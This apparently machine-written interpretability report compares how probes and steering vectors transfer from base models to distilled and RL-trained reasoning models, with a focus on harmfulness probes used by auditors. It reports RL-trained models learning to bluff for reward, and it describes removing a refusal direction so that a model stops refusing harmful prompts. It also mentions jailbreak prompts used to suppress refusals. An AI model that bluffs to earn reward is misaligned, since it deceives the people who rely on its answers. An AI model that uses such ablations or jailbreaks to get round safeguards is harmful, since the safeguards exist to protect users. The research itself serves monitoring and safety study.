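# Do concept directions survive better in distilled or in reinforcement-learning-trained reasoning models?

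## Two ways to train a reasoning model, and what it means for a concept direction to survive

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers have two main ways to build one from a base model, which is a language model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In distillation, they train the base model to reproduce a stronger model's worked solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the base model attempts problems, an automatic checker marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, divides the field the same way.

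Both kinds of training change the model's weights, which changes the numbers the model computes internally for a given text. Researchers have found that many concepts, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful, correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. A direction found in the base model may no longer be usable in the reasoning model, and this may depend on the kind of training.

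### Directions, probes and steering vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector of numbers per token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, it has 4,096 numbers per token.

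A concept direction is a direction in the residual stream along which activations differ when the concept is present or absent. The simplest way to find one is to subtract averages. A researcher collects, say, true statements and false statements, records the residual stream at one layer for each, and computes

$$v = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-},$$

where $\mu^{+}$ is the mean activation over the true statements and $\mu^{-}$ the mean over the false ones. Practice varies on which tokens to use. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) takes the last token of each text, while Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averages over the last eight.

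A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property of the text from one layer's activations. It computes a score $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the activation, $w$ a vector of weights and $b$ an offset. In the common logistic version, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score into a probability, so a score of zero gives a probability of 0.5. Fitting finds the $w$ and $b$ that make the training labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the mean difference depends only on the two class centres, whereas the logistic weights depend on every training activation and can therefore separate the classes better.

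The mean difference and the weights of a logistic probe can point in quite different directions even within one model. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe the typical case. Suppose truth lies along $(1, 0)$, and an unrelated feature that varies from text to text lies along $(1, 1)$. The mean difference lies along $(1, 0)$, because the unrelated feature averages away. A logistic probe classifies more accurately with weights along $(1, -1)$, which cancel the unrelated feature completely but lie 45 degrees from the truth direction. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* therefore keeps two versions of each vector. It uses the raw mean difference to trace causes inside the model, and a version corrected for the spread within each class only to measure accuracy.

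A steering vector is a vector that someone adds to the activations while the model runs, in order to change what it does. At a chosen layer the activation $h$ becomes

$$h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector $v$ is often the mean difference from above. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for experiments of this kind, repeats a test by Marks and Tegmark on Meta's LLaMA-2 models. Adding the truth direction to false statements closed 0.88 of the gap in the model's scores for "true" against "false", and subtracting it from true statements closed 0.98. The original figures were 0.85 and 0.97.

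### Distillation: supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's traces

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict a given target text token by token. For distillation the target is a reasoning trace, the full written-out solution from a stronger model, the teacher. The usual procedure, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, starts with a pool of questions, mostly in mathematics and coding. The teacher writes one or more solutions to each. Automatic checks then discard solutions with wrong answers, for instance by comparing a final number with the reference or by running code against tests. What remains is a set of pairs, each a question $q$ and a trace $c$, and training minimises

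$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,c)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid q)\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,c)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid q, c_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $c_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the trace. A token that the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a token that it gives a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Most of the training signal therefore comes from places where the teacher wrote something the base model would not have written.

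The standard example is the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned several open Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek-R1, and Tsatsos notes that these models had no RL stage of their own. In this report, "distilled model" means a model of this kind. Outsiders cannot fully check the recipe because DeepSeek did not release the data, and Zhang and colleagues caution that the account of how the company generated the traces is incomplete.

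### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check, without teacher traces. The model samples several answers to each question, and the program gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the higher-reward answers more likely and the lower-reward ones less likely, and the updated model samples again. In this report, an "RL-trained model" is one trained this way directly from a base model, which the literature often calls zero RL.

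The most common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses ("policy" is the RL word for the model that chooses the tokens). GRPO scores each answer against the other answers to the same question. If the group has $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

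If only the first of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If two of the four are correct, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training reinforces a correct answer less when the question is easier. When all four are correct or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

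In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models by zero RL and found that training failed unless the questions were at a difficulty the base model could already sometimes solve.

The full GRPO objective, which training maximises, is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i \mid q)}.$$

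The ratio $\rho_i$ compares the probability of answer $o_i$ under the current weights with its probability under the weights that generated it. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the value in SimpleRL-Zoo, making a good answer more probable no longer raises the objective once the answer is 20% more probable than it was at sampling. Zeng and colleagues apply the ratio to single tokens instead of whole answers. The last term penalizes the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities differ from those of a reference model.

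In practice, the KL term ties an RL-trained model only weakly to its base. Zeng and colleagues set its coefficient $\beta$ at 0.0001 for models up to 14 billion parameters and 0.001 for larger ones. DeepSeek set it at 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep pulling the model towards the original base. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) omits the KL term. Even where the term is present, it constrains output probabilities, not activations, so it does not directly protect a concept direction.

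Open-Reasoner-Zero, the second standard example of zero RL, starts from Qwen2.5 base models. It differs from SimpleRL-Zoo in using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. With Hu and colleagues' settings, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value model's prediction just before that token. GRPO has no value model and uses the group's average reward in place of the prediction. The reward is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but Open-Reasoner-Zero samples 64 answers per question, compared with 8 in SimpleRL-Zoo.

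Training data is on-policy if the model being trained has just sampled it, and off-policy otherwise. Distillation is entirely off-policy because every trace comes from the teacher. How on-policy RLVR is depends on the recipe. Hu and colleagues update the main network exactly once on each batch of fresh answers. Zeng and colleagues split each batch into smaller ones and update on each in turn, so every update after the first uses answers sampled from a slightly older version of the model.

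Some well-known models were trained with both methods. DeepSeek-R1, the teacher of the distilled family, went through a small round of SFT, then RL, then a larger round of SFT, and then more RL. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with RL alone. A result on a model trained with both methods is weak evidence about either one separately.

### Reading, geometry and causation

A concept direction can survive in at least three senses. It survives for reading if a probe fitted on the base model still separates the two classes when applied unchanged to the reasoning model. This transferred probe is usually evaluated by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. The direction survives geometrically if the mean difference between the classes points the same way in the reasoning model as in the base model. The angle between the two mean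 differences is called the rotation. The direction survives causally if adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model's activations still has the effect it had in the base model.

A layer with two coordinates is enough to show that one of these can hold without another. Suppose the base model places texts without the concept in a tight cluster around $(-1, 0)$ and texts with it in a tight cluster around $(1, 0)$. The mean difference is $v = (2, 0)$. The probe's score is the first coordinate, with a threshold of zero. Later layers depend only on the first coordinate, so adding $v$ to a text without the concept makes the model behave as if the concept were there. Training could change the model in the following ways.

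| Change during training | Base probe, unchanged | Rotation | Adding the base vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class centres move to (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | Classifies correctly | 45° | Works as before |
| Class centres move to (2, 0) and (4, 0) | Ranks correctly, but labels every text positive | 0° | Works as before |
| Class centres stay put; later layers now depend only on the second coordinate | Classifies correctly | 0° | No effect |
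| Class centres move to (0, −1) and (0, 1); later layers now depend on both coordinates | Guesses | 90° | Works as before |

The first row holds because, as Tsatsos explains, the score depends only on the component of the activation along $w$, so movement at right angles to $w$ cannot change it. In the second row, the direction has not turned and the ranking is perfect, so the AUC is 1, but a monitor using its old threshold would flag everything. In the third row, steering has stopped working, but neither a probe nor an angle would reveal this.

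Tsatsos also gives a reference point for how much a rotation should lower a probe's AUC. If the two classes are equal round Gaussian clouds and the direction turns by an angle $\theta$, a transferred probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation available in the new model. The AUC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $d'$ is the distance between the class means of the probe's scores, in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $d' = 2$ the AUC is 0.92. A rotation of 30 degrees lowers it to 0.89, which few users would notice, and a rotation of 60 degrees lowers it to 0.76. On this account, moderate rotations lower the AUC only slightly, so an angle reported without an AUC can make the damage look worse than it is.

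The figures are for classes that stay as far apart as before. In the first row of the table, the centres end up 1.41 times as far apart (the separation ratio), which exactly offsets the share lost to the rotation. A transferred probe can therefore keep its old AUC and still score well below a probe fitted afresh on the new model (the own probe). Its score on the new model should be compared with both its score on the base model and the own probe's score.

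The gap between reading and causation also appears in real models. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a probe on the language model Minerva-7B that told true from false premises with an accuracy of 0.77. In 25 prompts where the model had suppressed the correct answer, removing the probe's direction from the activations never restored it, while removing the direction of the false answer token restored it in 11. This is one model and a small set of prompts, but a count of zero is unlikely to be noise. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes one way this can happen. It calls a direction "dead weight" for a probe if the probe puts a large weight on it although changing the activation along it barely changes the output. The paper's standard for causation is that a shift in the represented value should move the output by the amount the true relationship predicts, which is stricter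 than requiring any change at all.

Mean differences seem to work better than logistic weights for steering. Marks and Tegmark found them about as accurate for classification and more closely tied to the model's outputs. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) found a similar result with a different intervention, which flipped the sign of the activation's component along the probe's direction. The mean difference affected the output significantly more than the logistic direction did, although the effects were more erratic in early layers. If a logistic probe transfers, that is therefore weak evidence that steering will too.

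### Why the training method matters

Survival matters in practice because it lets people reuse probes. A probe for harmful requests needs only a few hundred labelled examples and takes very little compute to run, which makes it attractive to an outside auditor with access to a model's internals. But developers followed each of the four base models that Tsatsos studied with at least a chat model and a distilled reasoning model within months. If the probe survives, the auditor can carry it over to the new models. Otherwise, the auditor must first notice that the old probe has failed, then collect labelled prompts, extract activations and fit a new probe for every release.

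Findings about one kind of model may also not apply to the other. Distillation is now the usual way to make small reasoning models, partly because DeepSeek reported that small models trained by RL alone may not match distilled ones. Small open models are also the ones whose internals a researcher with modest hardware can study. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, argue that what a reasoning model learns depends on which of the two methods produced it. If they are right, a finding about directions in a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model may not hold even for DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs were used to train it.

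## Applying base-model probes to released reasoning models

The most direct way to test whether a concept direction can still be used to detect its concept after further training is to fit a probe on a base model and run it, unchanged, on a model trained from that base. Tsatsos did this with a probe for harmful requests and four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, and found almost no loss of AUC. The evidence on reinforcement learning is more limited. Tsatsos tried the same kind of probe on a few RL-trained models, but they had hardly changed from their bases. Other researchers have tracked a fixed probe through RL training, using different starting models and concepts.

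### How the experiment worked

The four base models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. For each one, Tsatsos tested the distilled model and the chat model released by the base model's developer. All the models in a family split text into the same tokens, and Tsatsos used raw prompts without the usual chat formatting, so they received identical input.

The prompts came from XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts for finding models that refuse too readily. The safe prompts deliberately include alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, while its unsafe counterpart is "How can I kill a person?" A classifier that relied on the word "kill" would fail on this pair. The labels mark which prompts a well-calibrated model should refuse, regardless of which ones these models did refuse.

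Tsatsos averaged each prompt's residual stream at one layer over the last eight tokens, standardized each coordinate using its mean and standard deviation over the training prompts, and fit a logistic probe. When applying the probe to another model, Tsatsos kept the base model's means and standard deviations. This makes the test strict, because recomputing them on the new model would have corrected for any overall shift in the activations.

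XSTest has 18 types of prompt, which Tsatsos merged into eight groups so that safe prompts stayed together with their unsafe counterparts. Each probe was trained on seven groups and scored on the eighth. Choosing the layer by its score on the eighth group would have inflated the AUC, so the choice used only the seven training groups. For every layer, Tsatsos fitted a mean-difference classifier on six of them, scored it on the remaining one, repeated this with each of the seven held out in turn, and kept the layer with the best average score. The chosen layer was fairly stable for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, falling between 17 and 19 of 28 in seven of the eight folds, but varied more for Llama-3.1-8B, from 12 to 23.

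### Results on the distilled models

The table gives means over the eight held-out groups. The last column applies the cos θ formula from the previous section to the own probe's AUC and the angle. It shows the AUC the transferred probe would have had if the rotation had lowered it by the full predicted amount.

| Base model | Base probe on base | Same probe on distilled model | Distilled model's own probe | Rotation | AUC predicted from the angle |
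|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.93 |

Distillation rotated the safety direction (the mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts) by 30.5 to 35.1 degrees, but the base-model probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010. Its AUC on the distilled model was 0.006 to 0.033 lower than that of the distilled model's own probe. An auditor would lose roughly that much AUC by reusing the base-model probe instead of collecting labels and fitting a new one.

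These results do not show that the loss is zero. The 95% interval for Qwen2.5-Math-7B reaches down to a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that all the XSTest intervals are too narrow. Any two folds share six of their seven training groups, so their results are not independent. Averages can also hide a failure on one kind of prompt. With a single fixed layer per family, the change for Llama-3.1-8B was −0.019, and two groups caused most of it: prompts about historical events lost 0.125 and prompts about privacy lost 0.062. (The paper's running text puts the largest fixed-layer loss at 0.013, but its table has the −0.019.)

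An independent set of 2,474 prompts avoids the problem of overlapping folds. It contains 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts, all from the benchmark OR-Bench, plus 500 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Tsatsos fitted each probe once on all of XSTest and measured how well it separated the toxic prompts from the benign ones that sound harmful.

| Base model | Base probe on base | Change on distilled model (95% interval) | Distilled model's own probe |
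|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | −0.010 (−0.024 to +0.005) | 0.746 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | +0.042 (+0.027 to +0.056) | 0.713 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | +0.011 (−0.000 to +0.022) | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | −0.015 (−0.026 to −0.003) | 0.847 |

The probes were much weaker on this set than on XSTest, but distillation did not consistently make them worse. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest loss on XSTest and the largest gain here, which suggests that differences of this size between families mean little.

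### Why a rotated direction can still work

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the clearest case of a large rotation with almost no loss. The distilled model's own probe had an AUC of 0.881. Inverting $\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$ gives a separation of

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.881) \approx 1.67.$$

The cosine of 34.9 degrees is 0.82. If the transferred probe had kept only that fraction of the separation achieved by the model's own probe, its separation would have been about 1.37 and its AUC about 0.83. The observed AUC of 0.875 corresponds to a separation of 1.63, about 98% of the own probe's.

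The prediction fails because it assumes the classes are equally spread in every direction. Movement at right angles to the probe's weights leaves its scores unchanged, so a rotation caused by such movement does not reduce the old probe's performance, however large the angle. The old probe performs worse than a new one only if the new one can use the extra distance between the classes.

For example, two classes might lie 2 units apart along the first coordinate, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and a probe might use only that coordinate. Training then separates the class means by 1.4 units along the second coordinate as well, which turns the mean difference by 35 degrees. The old probe still has a $d'$ of 2. If the standard deviation along the second coordinate is also 1, a new probe reaches 2.44, and the old one keeps 82% of that, which matches cos 35°. If the standard deviation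 there is 3, the added separation is small compared with the spread, so a new probe reaches only 2.05 and the old one keeps 97% of that.

In the other three families, the transferred probe kept 88%, 92% and 95% of the available separation, against predictions of 82% to 86%. Tsatsos describes this pattern as consistent with part of the rotation being at right angles to the probe's weights, but calls it exploratory. The excess over the prediction has a p-value of 0.035 based on only four family averages, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the only family whose own interval excludes zero. On the chat models, the difference between the measured and predicted values had no consistent sign.

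Distillation rotated the safety direction by 30 to 35 degrees, but it seems to have rotated many kinds of directions by similar amounts, and there is no sign that it singled out harmfulness. Tsatsos compared the safety direction with 38 control directions built from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five of these were mean differences between two sets of four prompt groups, one for each way to split the eight groups. The other three were based on whether a prompt opened with "How", had a capitalised word anywhere but at the start, or was longer than the median. In three families, the safety direction rotated slightly more than all 35 split directions, and in Qwen2.5-Math-7B it rotated slightly less than all of them, with margins of about 0.01 in cosine. The prompt-length direction rotated more than the safety direction in every family.

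All of these angles depend on how the activations are scaled. Tsatsos first divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations. Without that step, a few coordinates with very large values dominate the cosine, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the fold.

### What the probe reads, and false alarms

Tsatsos compared the base-model probes with classifiers that saw only the text of the prompt. The best text classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, and the probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. On the OR-Bench prompts it scored 0.640, and the probes' advantage ranged from 0.03 (Llama-3.1-8B) to 0.20 (Qwen2.5-32B). Part of what survived distillation is therefore a representation of alarming wording. A model needs to track wording for almost any task, so this probe's survival is weaker evidence about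 whether subtler concepts survive, such as whether the model believes its own answer.

The false alarms support the same conclusion. On the base models, at the default threshold of zero, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of the ordinary Alpaca instructions, but also 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these benign prompts.

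That increase matters because the AUC barely changed. The most likely explanation is that distillation raised the scores of both classes, so an auditor who kept the old threshold would get many more false alarms. Thresholds did not transfer between datasets either, even on the base models. A threshold chosen to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Resetting the threshold requires some labelled prompts, so reuse saves less work than one would expect from the AUCs.

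The experiment also took all its activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. It therefore didn't test whether the same probe would work on the thousands of tokens that follow, which contain the behaviour that is new in a reasoning model. The distilled models all come from a single recipe, DeepSeek's, applied to Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 bases, and the experiment ran them on raw prompts, which is not how people use them. Tsatsos only read the activations and never changed them, so the experiment didn't test steering.

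### Probes and dictionaries on chat models

Chat models are a useful comparison because researchers have studied transfer to them for longer. In Tsatsos's experiment, chat training rotated the safety direction by 17.1 to 33.6 degrees, less than distillation did in every family. The probe's AUC on XSTest changed by −0.006 to +0.027. AUC rose by 0.027 and 0.006 in the two Qwen models with the smallest rotations, both about 17 degrees, so the angle did not predict the change in AUC for chat models either.

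Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, found that probes often transferred well from base to chat models, but not reliably. They gave a base model sentences such as "This document describes" followed by the name of a country or an occupation, and fitted a linear regression from its activations to its own numerical answers to questions such as the average IQ in a country. They then applied the regression to the chat version and compared the predictions with the chat model's answers when a jailbreak prompt stopped it from refusing. They tested Yi-6B and two sizes of Gemma-2.

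For many attributes, especially those of countries, the base probe did about as well as one fitted on the chat model. It often did much worse for political figures and invented names, although the chat model's own probe often did poorly there too. A failure here is harder to interpret than one in Tsatsos's experiment, because XSTest's labels are the same for every model, whereas Shrivastava and Holtzman trained on the base model's answers and tested on the chat model's. If the chat model gives different answers, the correlation falls even if the representation has not changed.

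Other researchers have transferred whole dictionaries of directions, learned by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on each of six base models and applied them to the matching chat models. The dictionaries left about 7% to 8% more of the variance unexplained than on the base models with ordinary text. Most of the increase, about 5%, came from switching the input to chat conversations, and only 2% to 3% came from switching to the chat model. According to Tsatsos, earlier work by Kissane and colleagues found nearly perfect transfer for Mistral-7B but poor transfer for the first Gemma 2B model.

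The Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any degradation, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. This matters for the distillation results because three of Tsatsos's four model families have Qwen2.5 bases. If those bases already resemble chat models, probes trained on them may be unusually likely to keep working after further training.

Good reconstruction does not mean that each feature keeps its role. Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9, and found that the two models shared only 10% to 50% of their active features there, although the dictionary still captured much of the difference between them. They call this feature drift: the directions remain useful, but they respond to different inputs. (On this measure distillation is a sizeable change, since Tsatsos's distilled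 models had average cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 with their bases.)

Feature drift can make a tool built on the base model less effective, as an experiment on refusal in Gemma-2-2B shows. Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful prompts, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's. Only 5 features appeared in both lists. They used each list to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction, which is the mean difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and then removed the rebuilt direction from the chat model as it ran. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 1.0 to about 0.1 with the features chosen on the chat model, but only to about 0.7 with those chosen on the base model. When they instead added the rebuilt direction on harmless prompts, the model refused about half the time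 with the chat model's features and less than 5% of the time with the base model's.

The main obstacle was probably predicting, from the base model alone, which features refusal would later use, rather than the dictionary. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a base dictionary for Gemma could reconstruct the refusal direction with a cosine of 0.86, compared with 0.98 for one fine-tuned on chat data. A base model already represents harmfulness, so a probe for it can transfer, whereas refusal comes largely from chat training. This suggests that, in reasoning models, a probe for a concept the base model already represents should survive more easily than one for a behaviour that reasoning training creates.

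*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a fixed dictionary to measure how far each feature's mean activation moves between the start and end of RL training. This requires a dictionary that still fits the later checkpoints, so reconstruction tests like those of Galichin and colleagues have to come first.

Even a probe that transfers perfectly may be a poor guide to what the new model will say. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models and their post-trained versions. When the task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text, probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not. Post-training made the answers worse by an average of 0.34 in $d'$. In the two models with a published checkpoint for each stage, the change came during SFT. The models still represented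 the relevant information, but training had altered how they turned it into an answer.

### The SimpleRL-Zoo checkpoints

Only Tsatsos's preliminary run applied the same probes to both distilled and RL-trained reasoning models built on the same bases. It included an RL-trained model from SimpleRL-Zoo for each family. On XSTest prompts, these models' activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's and a relative distance of 0.006 to 0.018. The safety direction rotated by less than 3 degrees, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 to the original. The probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002.

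Tsatsos left these models out of the main study, reasoning that they had barely changed and so could not be used to test whether a probe survives change. The records of this run are also less complete. For example, Tsatsos did not note which of three SimpleRL releases the run used for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Probe scores changed by at most 0.002 after reinforcement learning and by up to 0.011 after distillation, but the distillation changes are within the noise, so there is no established loss for RL to improve on. The RL-trained models' activations are also so similar to the base models' that almost any probe for any concept would score nearly the same as before. The result therefore reflects how little these models moved, not how RL treats concept directions. A very short distillation run might change the scores just as little. A fair comparison needs an RL-trained model that has moved about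 as far from its base as the distilled one, or a distilled model that has moved as little as these RL-trained ones.

An old probe will work on these checkpoints for prompts like those in XSTest. The result also suggests a simple check for other releases. A user can run a few hundred unlabelled prompts through the base and the new model and compare both the activations and the probe's scores. If neither has changed, the probe and its threshold can stay as they are. Comparing the scores matters because a few very large coordinates can keep the cosine similarity between activations high while smaller ones change. The check covers only the text it is run on. An RL-trained model may differ more from its base when it is partway through its own solution to a mathematics problem, which this run did not examine.

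### Fixed probes followed through RL training

Better evidence on RL comes from training runs that visibly changed the model. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied when RL teaches a model to bluff. In their main task, the model gets some facts and rules and must decide whether a goal statement follows from them. It can answer DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow. They deliberately give some reward for DERIVABLE even without a valid proof. If the honest alternative gets too little reward in comparison, the model learns under GRPO to answer DERIVABLE every time.

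Before RL, they fitted a logistic probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the goal was derivable. At the chosen layer it was 99% accurate. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, each of which gave the honest answer on at most 1% of the underivable problems. The probe's AUC was still 0.92 to 0.99, but its accuracy at the original threshold had dropped to between 51% and 73%. Probes refitted on the same models were 97.5% to 98.8% accurate.

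In the runs that stayed honest, underivable problems had average scores between −9 and −18, below the threshold of zero. In the collapsed runs, their averages rose to between +2 and +13. These were still lower than the averages for derivable problems, which were +22 to +27, but most underivable problems were now above the threshold. This resembles the rise in false alarms on the distilled models, but is more extreme. In the runs that stayed honest, the old probe was still 91% to 99.6% accurate without any adjustment.

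This is a harder test than the SimpleRL-Zoo checkpoints provide, because training completely changed the model's answers on the question the probe was reading. However, the model is not RL-trained in the sense used here, because its starting point was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model that Bottman and Oblomkov had fine-tuned further on the task. They fitted the probe after that fine-tuning, so the comparison isolates the effect of RL, but on one small model and a synthetic task. On a harder version of the task, where the original probe was only 90% accurate, its AUC in six collapsed runs ranged from 0.895 to 0.953. They also cite a study by Fel and colleagues, who found that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable even when training uses its score, provided no gradient passes through the probe.

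Some probes hold up less well. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a probe through GRPO training on a coding reward. The score of the probe fitted on the base model fell at every checkpoint, from 0.864 to 0.714. When the probe was refitted at each checkpoint, its score fell only to 0.792. About half of the fixed probe's loss therefore remained after refitting, and the rest came from the old probe no longer matching the new model. According to the paper, these two parts do not correspond exactly to lost information and rotation.

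At the end of that run, the fixed probe scored 0.078 lower than the refitted one, more than twice the largest gap on Tsatsos's distilled models. This shows that a base probe is not always safe to use after RL training. It does not show that RL is worse than distillation, because the concepts and training data differ.

Reinforcement learning can apparently rotate concept directions too. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) fitted separate logistic probes to a base model and a public GRPO checkpoint. According to Bottman and Oblomkov's summary, GRPO preserved the refitted probe's accuracy but turned its direction. The base probe was not tested on the GRPO checkpoint, so the result does not show whether the old direction still worked. Angles between separately fitted probes also tend to exaggerate the change, because two regularised probes can differ even when the underlying directions agree. In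 Tsatsos's distilled models, the weights of the base probe and of a probe fitted to the distilled model were about 40 to 48 degrees apart, while the mean differences had turned by only 31 to 35 degrees. An angle between probe weights from an RL checkpoint therefore cannot be compared directly with the angles in the table for distillation.

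## Steering reasoning models with directions taken from related models

Tsatsos showed that an old probe can still read a distilled model, but did not change the model's activations. Steering changes them, so it tests whether the later layers still respond to a direction. Two experiments steered the same distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with different results. In one, a vector computed from its base model made it backtrack more often. In the other, a cognitive-bias vector had almost no effect, although the same method worked well in a chat model built on the same base.

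For RL, researchers have trained new steering vectors while keeping the models' weights fixed. Their results suggest that much of what RL adds is simple, but don't show whether vectors found before RL still work afterward.

### A backtracking vector from the base model

A model backtracks when it abandons its current approach and tries another, often after writing "Wait". Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* that DeepSeek-R1-Distill models backtrack much more than ordinary chat models. They used GPT-4o to label each sentence of a reasoning trace by its function, such as deduction, expressing uncertainty or backtracking. They then computed a mean-difference vector for each of several behaviours from the distilled models' own activations. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector increased backtracking,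 and subtracting the vector reduced it.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested whether a vector for backtracking can be found before any reasoning training. Their procedure had five steps:

1. They generated reasoning traces for 300 prompts in ten categories. Their paper gives DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as the model that wrote the traces, while Ward and colleagues' online summary gives DeepSeek-R1.
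2. GPT-4o marked the sentences in which the writer backtracked.
3. They ran the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, over the same traces and recorded its residual stream at layer 10 of 32. The base model only read this text and wrote none of it.
4. For each backtracking sentence, they took the activations from a short window about 13 to 8 tokens before it. This usually covers the start of the previous sentence.
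5. They averaged these activations and subtracted the average over the whole dataset.

Subtracting the overall average gives essentially the same vector as the mean difference defined earlier. If a fraction $p$ of the positions come before backtracking, the overall mean is $\mu = p\,\mu^{+} + (1-p)\,\mu^{-}$, so

$$v = \mu^{+} - \mu = (1-p)(\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}).$$

The direction is identical, and the length is almost the same because backtracking made up less than 2% of sentences.

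The early window matters because a vector taken from the backtracking sentence itself might represent only the word "Wait". Ward and colleagues also found that, with activations from the distilled model, the early window produced a more effective steering vector than the sentence did.

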